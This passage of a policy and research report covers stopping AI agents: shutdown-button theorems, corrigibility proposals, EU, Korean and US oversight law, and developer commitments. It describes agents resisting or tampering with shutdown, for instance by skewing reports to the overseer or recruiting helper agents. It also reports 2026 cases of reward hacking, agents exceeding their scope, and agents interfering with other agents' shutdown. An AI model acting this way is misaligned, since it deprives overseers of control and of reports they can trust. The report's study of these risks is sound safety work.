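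The proof for these two rules relies on several assumptions:

- The designers have given the robot the right rewards for its task.
- Rewards are bounded, and the robot's world has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other.
- The robot tries every action in every situation again and again without end, and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate.
- The button doesn't always work at first. The chance that a press takes effect may have to start below 100% and approach it only gradually, because constant interruption could keep the robot from exploring.

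The last of these is a problem for anyone who wants an emergency stop. The guarantee also concerns the long run, so it offers little assurance about a robot in its first week.

Orseau and Armstrong then proved a weaker version for an idealised learner that can master any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but is too demanding for any real computer to run. They offer this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It shows that an agent can be a very capable learner and still accept interruption. But they left open whether their approach extends to "policy-search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers mostly use such methods when they train language models by reinforcement, so the theorem doesn't cover the purchasing agent. It also doesn't cover an agent that has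 never been shut down and only reads about a shutdown in its email.

Companies that run several agents face a further difficulty, because an agent can learn from what happens when someone interrupts another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that keep learning safe when the agents take one another's actions into account. These conditions are not enough when each agent learns independently, unless the agents can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

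Acting as if no interruption will ever come also has a drawback, because the agent won't prepare for one. If the IT manager switched the purchasing agent off at two every night, he would want it to avoid leaving a contract half changed at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Why usefulness conflicts with indifference to the button

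A manager wants an AI agent that shuts down when she presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley proved three theorems about how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose it values running on at 10 and shutting down at 0, and expects the manager to press the button with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone is worth 7. If tampering cuts the probability to 0.05, tampering is worth 9.5, so the agent tampers. An agent with the opposite preference would try to get itself stopped, perhaps by placing absurd orders. Thornley proves that this holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

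- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead about what it will do next.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- Moving probability between two outcomes it rates as equal makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it rates A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it rates A at least as high as C.
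- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

He also assumes at this stage that tampering costs the agent nothing and changes only the chance of a press.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom be in that position. The theorem keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or rates them exactly equal. His example is an agent that discovers from zero to five facts in a short run or a long one, depending on when it is shut down. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 pairs, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. If it rated a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, for instance,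 it would have to prefer a long run with three to both. In at least 30 pairs, then, it prefers one length of run to the other and has a reason to influence the button.

Tampering usually takes time and effort, but the third theorem shows that this may not discourage an agent. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and preferences that don't depend on the other options. It also assumes that the agent has some patience and is indifferent between two histories with the same results at every step and the same moment of shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards an extra day without facts as no better than stopping. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown tonight, and a more patient agent would give up more.

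People want to use agents that can tell better results from worse ones and work towards a distant goal. By Thornley's theorems, these agents also have the most reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley doesn't claim that every real agent meets his conditions, and present-day language models may well be too inconsistent to do so. He regards the theorems as a guide to solutions, since any agent sure to leave the button alone must break at least one condition. After a first look at each condition, he found none that developers could clearly make an agent break while keeping it both useful and easy to shut down.

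### Attempts to make agents accept a stop

Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering, so that the third condition no longer holds. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. An agent trained not to block a button may still mislead the person who would press it, or get another agent to interfere, and no simple formula covers every kind of tampering. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

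*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, supports the first doubt with a theorem about new situations. For every set of learned rewards that favours shutdown in such a situation, there is another, equally consistent with training, that favours continuing. Thorstad replies that the two are far from equally likely because training teaches general lessons, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one either. He is probably right about most cases. His reply does less to answer the doubt about strength, because in July OpenAI's agents often described their attack as out of scope and carried on with it.

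Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that people usually ask before they stop something. His dog would prefer to eat whatever it has found on the pavement but drops it on command. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also have a reason not to defy them. Thorstad concludes that Thornley's argument supports fears of an existential catastrophe only if we also assume that agents will badly misunderstand human wishes or care little about them.

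This is a good reply to the claim that agents will ignore an emphatic warning of disaster, but it helps the manufacturer less. The company needs to be able to stop an agent over an ordinary matter, such as an order of bolts, as well as in a disaster. An agent can also interfere before anyone has asked it for anything, for example by describing an alarming pattern of orders as routine.

Another proposal is to compensate the agent for shutting down with exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected, so that it has no reason to prefer staying on or shutting down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that this indifference is fragile. If the agent could gain even slightly from using the shutdown button's hardware for something else, it would favour dismantling the button. It may also create helpers that have no shutdown button.

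Thornley has been exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which would compare only runs of the same length and have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thorstad objects that this would hurt performance. In a simple game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, such an agent picks each length half the time, however much more it could achieve in five. A buyer who cares mainly about control also has reason to object, since the agent still postpones its own shutdown half the time.

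Many people's first thought is to give the stop command **absolute priority** over everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the aim as making it always worse for an AI to block a shutdown instruction than to follow it. Non-Archimedean utilities are a scale of value on which no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one. An agent facing an ordinary penalty of 1,000 for disobeying would still disobey for a gain of 5,000, but under absolute priority no gain would be large enough.

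It is difficult to specify exactly what should get priority. If the rule is "never disobey a stop command", the agent can comply by preventing commands from reaching it. It could also switch itself off at once, because it can't disobey while it is off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. If the rule also forbids tampering, developers again have to define tampering.

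An AI system may accept being overridden if disobedience carries a very large penalty, even if obedience doesn't take absolute priority over its other goals. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a penalty produces obedience in one formal setting if obeying is possible, the agent's best course keeps the person vigilant, and shutting down does no harm on balance. The last two conditions are hard to meet because reviewers' attention lapses and some systems are dangerous to halt abruptly.

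Developers have to train either kind of priority into a language model because they can't program it in directly, so Thornley's doubts about generality and strength apply here too. I still expect such training to make most agents easier to stop, which makes it worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee that the manager can stop any given one.

### Putting the stop out of the agent's reach

In the first theorem, the agent tampers because this lowers the chance of a button press from 0.3 to 0.05. If tampering didn't change that chance, tampering and leaving the button alone would both be worth 7, and any effort spent on tampering would make it the worse choice. The agent's preferences would then no longer matter much, as with MuZero, because the override wouldn't need its cooperation.

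Some evidence suggests that companies shouldn't assume AI systems will cooperate when overridden. Financial Express reports that a September 2026 study of 17 models found that they interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in controls. All the runs took place in controlled settings.

The manufacturer can block the agent's account in the ordering system without the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent has no permission to change that system, renew its own credentials or create accounts for its helpers. A person or simple software should operate the stop, not a second agent. Perez thinks engineers have made real progress on keeping agents from resisting override but have no robust solution, and would require a working stop at every site where someone could halt an agent. If several stops were under separate control, an agent that got past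 one would still face the others.

The information that leads someone to press the stop button needs the same protection as the button itself, because an agent that can't touch the button may still influence whether someone presses it. If the manager learns about orders only from the agent's weekly summary, the agent can make her less likely to press it by leaving things out. She should get her figures from the ordering system and her alarms from software that the agent can't edit.

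How well a stop is protected from an agent depends on the agent's abilities, which developers can misjudge. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The theorems also use the agent's own estimate of its chances, so an agent that wrongly believes it can defeat a stop may do damage by trying. Training an agent to accept a stop is therefore still useful as a second protection in case the barrier has a flaw.

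Some jobs make it hard to separate an agent from the controls used to stop it. A purchasing agent can do its work without access to the company's access controls. But an agent that runs the company's servers and user accounts for the IT manager needs many of the permissions that would let it undo a stop. The manager would have to keep the stop on a system that this agent doesn't administer, and maintain that system himself.

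## Legal duties and company promises to keep people in charge

As of December 2026, the law seldom requires anyone to pay for a shutdown control that an AI agent can't access, or for people with the time to use it. The European Union has written the most detailed duties, but the earliest start in December 2027. South Korea's duties already apply but are much vaguer. The US government has rules for its own agencies, while the companies that build frontier models are subject mostly to promises they wrote themselves.

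The EU's AI Act applies its oversight duties only to "high-risk" systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk if its provider intends it either as a safety component of a product that needs outside certification, such as a lift or a toy, or for one of the sensitive purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. Buying steel doesn't obviously fit either description. But if the manufacturer also runs a second agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and rejects the weakest, that agent is used for hiring, which is an Annex III purpose.

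### Article 14, clause by clause

Most of Article 14 binds the provider, here the firm that develops and sells the hiring agent. The provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. According to the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider may build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting, so an agent that rejects applicants by itself needs more of them than one that only sorts files.

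The provider must also supply the agent in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand and monitor. The overseer can grasp what the agent does well and badly, and notice when it malfunctions. The personnel manager should learn, for instance, that it scores foreign degrees erratically.
2. Stay alert to automation bias. She keeps the risk in mind, above all when the agent recommends and she decides.
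3. Interpret the output. She can tell whether a score of 20 means a weak candidate or a file the agent couldn't read.
4. Decline or override. In any particular case she can leave the agent out of it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced, for example by putting a rejected applicant back on the shortlist.
5. Intervene or stop. She can step in while the agent is running, or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

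An inspector can test the override and stop functions by reversing a decision and pressing the stop button. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test because it is a state of mind. A provider might claim to have dealt with it by putting a warning on the screen, but people who know about a bias can still have it.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list rests on the naive assumptions that a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that someone can always halt it and reverse what it did. If the hiring agent sends 300 rejections overnight, the manager can reinstate the applicants in the morning, but some of them may already have accepted other jobs. They also point out that a shutdown triggered by particular events works only if somebody foresaw those events. The criticism is fair for reversal and automatic shutdowns, but it applies less to the stop button, because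 a person can press one for a reason nobody foresaw.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. For the hiring agent, it might mean that no more rejections go out and no application is lost. According to Perez, whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which of its parts someone stopped and what they preserved at each step, and he found no law that deals with this. He also quotes a recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding on its own, under which a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that the system itself can't override. This is the principle of keeping the stop out of the agent's reach, but the binding duty doesn't include it.

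One use, remote biometric identification, has an extra safeguard. When a system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the deployer may not act on the match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each catches 60% of wrong matches and they judge independently, both miss only 16%. If each catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's trial, both miss about 75%. Two people who see the same picture and confidence score are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and in those settings a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

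### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the manufacturer. The manufacturer must use the hiring agent according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that an AI system is making or helping to make decisions about them.

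Article 26 also requires the company to suspend use of the agent if it has reason to think that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. The company must inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay", but the article sets no time limit for the suspension itself. After a serious incident, the company must inform the provider immediately.

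Gardhouse and colleagues argue that there is a gap between the two articles, because the provider has to specify oversight measures but the deployer's general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly oblige it to set up complex ones. A stricter reading is at least as plausible, since the provider has to describe the measures in the instructions for use and the deployer has to follow those instructions. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures, which seems to let it decide how to carry them out but not whether to. No court can settle the question before the duties apply.

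Who counts as the deployer also matters. The Commission's November 2026 guidelines on a different part of the Act, the transparency rules, describe the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that left its hiring to a recruitment firm could also leave the oversight duties to that firm.

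### When the duties start

The high-risk rules for the purposes listed in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026. In July, days before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The reasons given in its recitals are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan for another delay.

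| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
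| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III purposes such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for regulated products and their safety components |

The provisions that took effect in December 2026 concern banned content and the marking of AI output (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). They don't require anyone to oversee or stop an agent.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. This rule applies to the type and model rather than to each copy, so a provider that sells its first hiring agent in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption probably helps simple, static software more than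 agents, because a provider that replaces the underlying model every few months will struggle to claim that the design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Would the purchasing agent count?

The purchasing agent almost certainly falls outside Articles 14 and 26 if its provider sells it only for purchasing. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the Annex III fields as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and life or health insurance, law enforcement, migration and justice. Ordering steel isn't among them. The agent also isn't a safety component, even if it buys parts for brakes, because the Omnibus limits that term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent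 or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant only for efficiency, automation or convenience.

Suppliers' staff who correspond with the agent are entitled to know that it is an AI system. The Act requires little else, and it does not require that anyone be able to stop the agent.

How the provider markets the agent could change this. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A general office assistant could therefore fall under the rules, while a purchasing-only product that places the same steel orders would not.

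The manufacturer could also bring itself under the rules by accident. Suppose the purchasing manager lets the agent divide work among her three buyers and report which of them is slow. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists task allocation and employee monitoring as typical high-risk uses. If the original provider never intended these uses, the manufacturer has changed the system's purpose and legally becomes its provider, with Article 14's design duties. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

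Skadden notes that systems are exempt from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. But according to Legal 500, the draft guidelines consider a system's actual influence, so having a human formally make the final decision may not be enough to qualify for the exemption. That is sensible because people often approve whatever a machine proposes.

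The rules don't cover ordinary purchasing because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A cancelled steel contract costs the company money but doesn't directly threaten any of these. The gap is more worrying when agents harm strangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were practising cyberattacks, which is also not an Annex III purpose.

### Korea and the United States

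Korea's Framework Act on AI has been in force since January 2026. Perez reports that it requires providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, to "assign human management and oversight". It also requires operators to manage risk throughout a system's life and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The Act doesn't specify what the overseer must be able to do. Perez observes that nobody can respond to an accident or oversee a system properly without being able to stop it, but the Act doesn't require that ability.

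A Korean company that assigns no overseer can be fined only if the science minister investigates, orders it to correct the violation, and it ignores the order. The fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,000).

In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system must provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, train the people who operate it and, where practicable, give it a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency that can't must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

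| Rule | Who must arrange oversight | What overseers must be able to do | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The provider designs for it and the deployer assigns people | Monitor, interpret, override, and stop in a safe state | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Korea, high-impact AI (since January 2026) | The provider | Not specified | An order to correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
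| US federal agencies, high-impact AI (memorandum of April 2025) | The agency that uses the system | Intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable | The agency must stop using the system |

The US rule imposes no fine, but losing the system may worry an official more than a $20,000 fine would worry a large Korean company. The rule's weakness is the waiver, because the agency that wants to use the system also decides whether to exempt itself.

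AI laws in American states generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose, according to Perez's survey, which found no provision for stopping an AI system in Colorado's SB 26-189 (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its current form on 1 January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception in a test designed to bring it out. Neither law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model.

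### Standards that nobody has to follow

Three widely used documents describe a stop more clearly than Korean law does, but none of them is binding:

- The OECD's AI principles call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system.
- The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, has the firmest wording. It describes mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system as "in place and applied".
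- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suggests a rollback plan and support for turning features off.

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. But Perez classes the passage on rollback as guidance only, so certification doesn't prove that the company can switch off its AI systems.

A buyer can make such wording binding by putting it in a contract. The manufacturer could require the seller of its purchasing agent to meet the NIST text and, before the first payment, to demonstrate that the agent can be stopped. Since the AI Act probably won't cover that agent, a contract may give the company its only enforceable right to a working stop.

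### What model developers have promised

The EU asks more of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Every signatory must assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories have also promised to withhold, restrict or withdraw any model whose risk they judge unacceptable. But Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific measures in the code for controlling agents, such as oversight procedures or emergency stops. They also write that following the code gives a company a presumption of conformity with the law, but a recital of the July regulation contradicts this.

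The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for such risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies four responsibilities that each signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need staff, money, information and computing power. When OpenAI staff let the run with the agents' message board continue on 27 June, someone with clear ownership of the risk might have decided otherwise, though they would still have needed to find out what the board was for.

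Developers have also published frameworks of their own. Perez compared what they promise about halting:

| Document | Promise about halting |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment "as needed", in two of its three scenarios about competitors |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards |
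| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024), signed by many developers | Delay or withhold development or deployment |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | None |

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. It recommends four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time, and a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, which Perez cites, calls the accord toothless. An outside auditor could still help by checking whether a company can stop its agents,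 but the accord doesn't recommend that check.

Perez concludes that none of the three developers' frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. They apply before a release or at a stage of development, when someone decides whether to go ahead, so they leave out much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a decision to withhold the model from the public would have come too late to prevent the attack. Perez finds that Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer. It calls for the company's developers to describe how to roll a system back, how to turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. But it presupposes that the means to make these changes exist and doesn't require anyone to build them.

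The finding covers only published frameworks, and a company can have rules outside its own. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, applies to running agents and is fairly strict. The code of practice also commits signatories to withdraw a model in some circumstances, though taking a product off the market doesn't necessarily stop an agent in the middle of a task. The developers have promises and procedures for stopping, but they lack a public commitment specifying who may stop a running model, on what evidence, and what must happen before it starts again.

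### What the developers did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI went well beyond their frameworks. In February, Anthropic rolled back part of the training of Mythos Preview after finding that the model was reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In April, it froze some of the environments in which it trains models by trial and error. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It continued developing the model, but paused internal work that didn't meet stronger security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments.

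In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

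The frameworks lead one to expect that a company will sometimes shelve a release. The September pause is better evidence against a pessimistic reading of Perez, because OpenAI committed to stop running a model with tools, which is what an agent does, and no framework required it to. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI chose when to pause, what the pause covered and the conditions for restarting. Outsiders may not even learn that a pause took place. Anthropic didn't disclose its February and April measures until 31 August, in a document that also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace.

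Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its employees, could help with the secrecy. Dario Amodei proposed them on 12 September, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement that day. Such evaluators should learn far more than METR and Redwood could in their short investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who had read the June alert could have asked why the test was still running.

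Perez points out, however, that proposals of this kind concern the pace of development and leave open who may halt a system in operation. An evaluator who finds a dangerous agent still has to persuade an employee to switch it off. The pledge is also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. Giving evaluators the right to tell a regulator what they see would make the arrangement harder to end, even if only the company's own staff could switch a system off.

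### Enforcement up to December 2026

Nobody can yet enforce Articles 14 and 26, so there are no decisions on what they mean. Legal 500 reports that Germany has already put its Federal Network Agency in charge of supervising the Act and made its financial regulator responsible for AI in regulated financial services. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office power to demand access to systems under its supervision and explanations of how they work. The Office can also impose daily penalties on an operator that refuses to cooperate, of up to 5% of the operator's average daily turnover.

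The first visible step against developers came in November under the rules on general-purpose models, when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 16 November the AI Office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The questioning was still far from a fine, but companies that had largely controlled what the public learned about the summer's incidents now had to deal with an authority that could penalise them.

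### How anyone would measure "effective" oversight

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is and which metrics they used. Article 14, which covers human oversight, has no similar requirement to declare how well the oversight works. Nobody will have to state how often the personnel manager notices the hiring agent's mistakes, although the provider will have to state how often the agent is right. Korean law calls for oversight without defining what would make it adequate, and the US memorandum calls only for oversight that suits the use.

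The vagueness can be defended on the grounds that a single measure could hardly suit border checks, credit scores and toys. Requiring staff to catch a set share of the AI's errors would also tempt companies to test them with easy ones. Because safeguards must match the risk, regulators can demand stronger ones when the risk is greater.

Article 26 also gives companies room to comply on paper. Suppose the personnel manager has to review 400 rejections a day at 30 seconds each. She may well have the competence, training and authority the article requires. The "necessary support" it also requires could include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time. If she approves nearly all the rejections, Green's complaint that a nominal human check provides cover for a bad system would apply to her company, yet an inspector would struggle to identify which clause the company had broken.

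The Commission can still fill the gap before December 2027. It has to issue guidelines on Article 14 and, since the Omnibus, on Article 26 as well. It could use them to ask for the share of planted errors that overseers catch, and for the time between an alarm and a complete halt in a drill. A provider could measure the time to halt before it sells the system. The deployer would have to measure the share of errors caught, because that depends on how many decisions its overseers receive and how long they have for each.

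## Government power to order an AI system stopped

The AI Act gives the personnel manager a stop button for her hiring agent, but it gives no public official power over that button. The company promises also don't settle what happens when a developer thinks its model is safe and a government disagrees. Such a disagreement arose in the United States in June 2026, and no law had been written to deal with it.

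### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. In the public version, programs called classifiers passed any request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Perez recounts that three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

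The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards. It did not disclose any specific national-security finding, publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

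The government had a reasonable case for acting fast, because if the bypass turned a public chatbot into a hacking tool, proof of harm would have come too late. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and the models returned in stages, with Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July. That suggests the weakness was real and fixable. But the directive was poorly suited to its purpose. Its restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too, and outsiders couldn't check the government's reasons, so they couldn't have known if the order was meant to punish Anthropic for something else.

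### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez argues that any power to stop an AI system has to specify what can be stopped, who may order it, what evidence is needed, and whose knowledge counts. In June, Anthropic could cut off access for everybody but not for foreigners alone. The Commerce Department acted under powers meant for exports. The two sides disagreed about what a known bypass proved and who should have the final judgement on the model's safety.

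To find out whether existing rules do better, Perez surveyed forty statutes, orders, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. He says his list is probably incomplete, and it leaves out laws about older activities that now use AI, such as a Texas law that requires officials to suspend or restrict a self-driving vehicle that isn't safe to operate. His count therefore somewhat understates governments' power over AI, at least in self-driving vehicles.

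Most of the seven laws don't provide a way to halt a running system. The Chinese measures provide for suspending a service, usually after the provider has refused to correct a violation. California's act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older of the two Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation, and the EU law relies on the company's own stop button and its duty to suspend use. Government powers differ considerably among these three places.

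| Law | What officials can stop | Who may order it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The supply of a general-purpose model, which the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall | The European Commission | When the Commission considers it necessary |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The running of a system and the service it provides | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
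| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The system itself, through temporary suspension or recall | The competent state agencies | After a serious incident, when necessary |

The EU article is headed "power to request measures", but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power is weak against a developer that is only testing a model, because a model that isn't on the market can't be withdrawn from it.

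Korea's power applies to a running system, and an agency can use it before anyone is hurt. But the same article only lets the science minister recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown. An agency could therefore order a stop that a company cannot carry out, and the company might well cite this as the "good cause" that excuses it from complying. Korea's newer AI act mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to build it.

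Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national ones. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also order a suspension without waiting to see whether they act. Oddly, the authority has more power over older systems. Those already running when the law took effect have 12 to 18 months to comply, and during that time the authority can seek their suspension because of a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

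### What can be stopped

A government order to stop an AI system works only if someone can carry it out, so it matters whether systems keep running because nobody has the legal authority to stop them or because nobody has a working way to do it. Perez tried to separate these two causes in a study of 1,213 incidents, in which about 80% of the harmful systems were not stopped. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue kept by a nonprofit. For each incident, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have.

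Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew 76 of the systems themselves, agencies or other executive bodies ordered 58 stopped, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped the remaining 32. In 340 of the other 972 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a way to stop the system was possible but nobody had put one in place. Perez classed 506 of these as lacking legal authority and 126 as lacking technology.

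For agents, the same data suggest that giving somebody the power to order a stop is not the main thing governments need to do, although that last result alone would suggest it is.

| Kind of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only produces output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |
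| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Systems that only produce output account for 538 of the 632 cases, so they largely determine the total. Many of these cases involve deepfakes and other AI-made content that spread on platforms, and Perez's coding rules counted such harms as legal gaps by definition. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that no software can reliably screen such content in advance would classify many of them as technical gaps instead.

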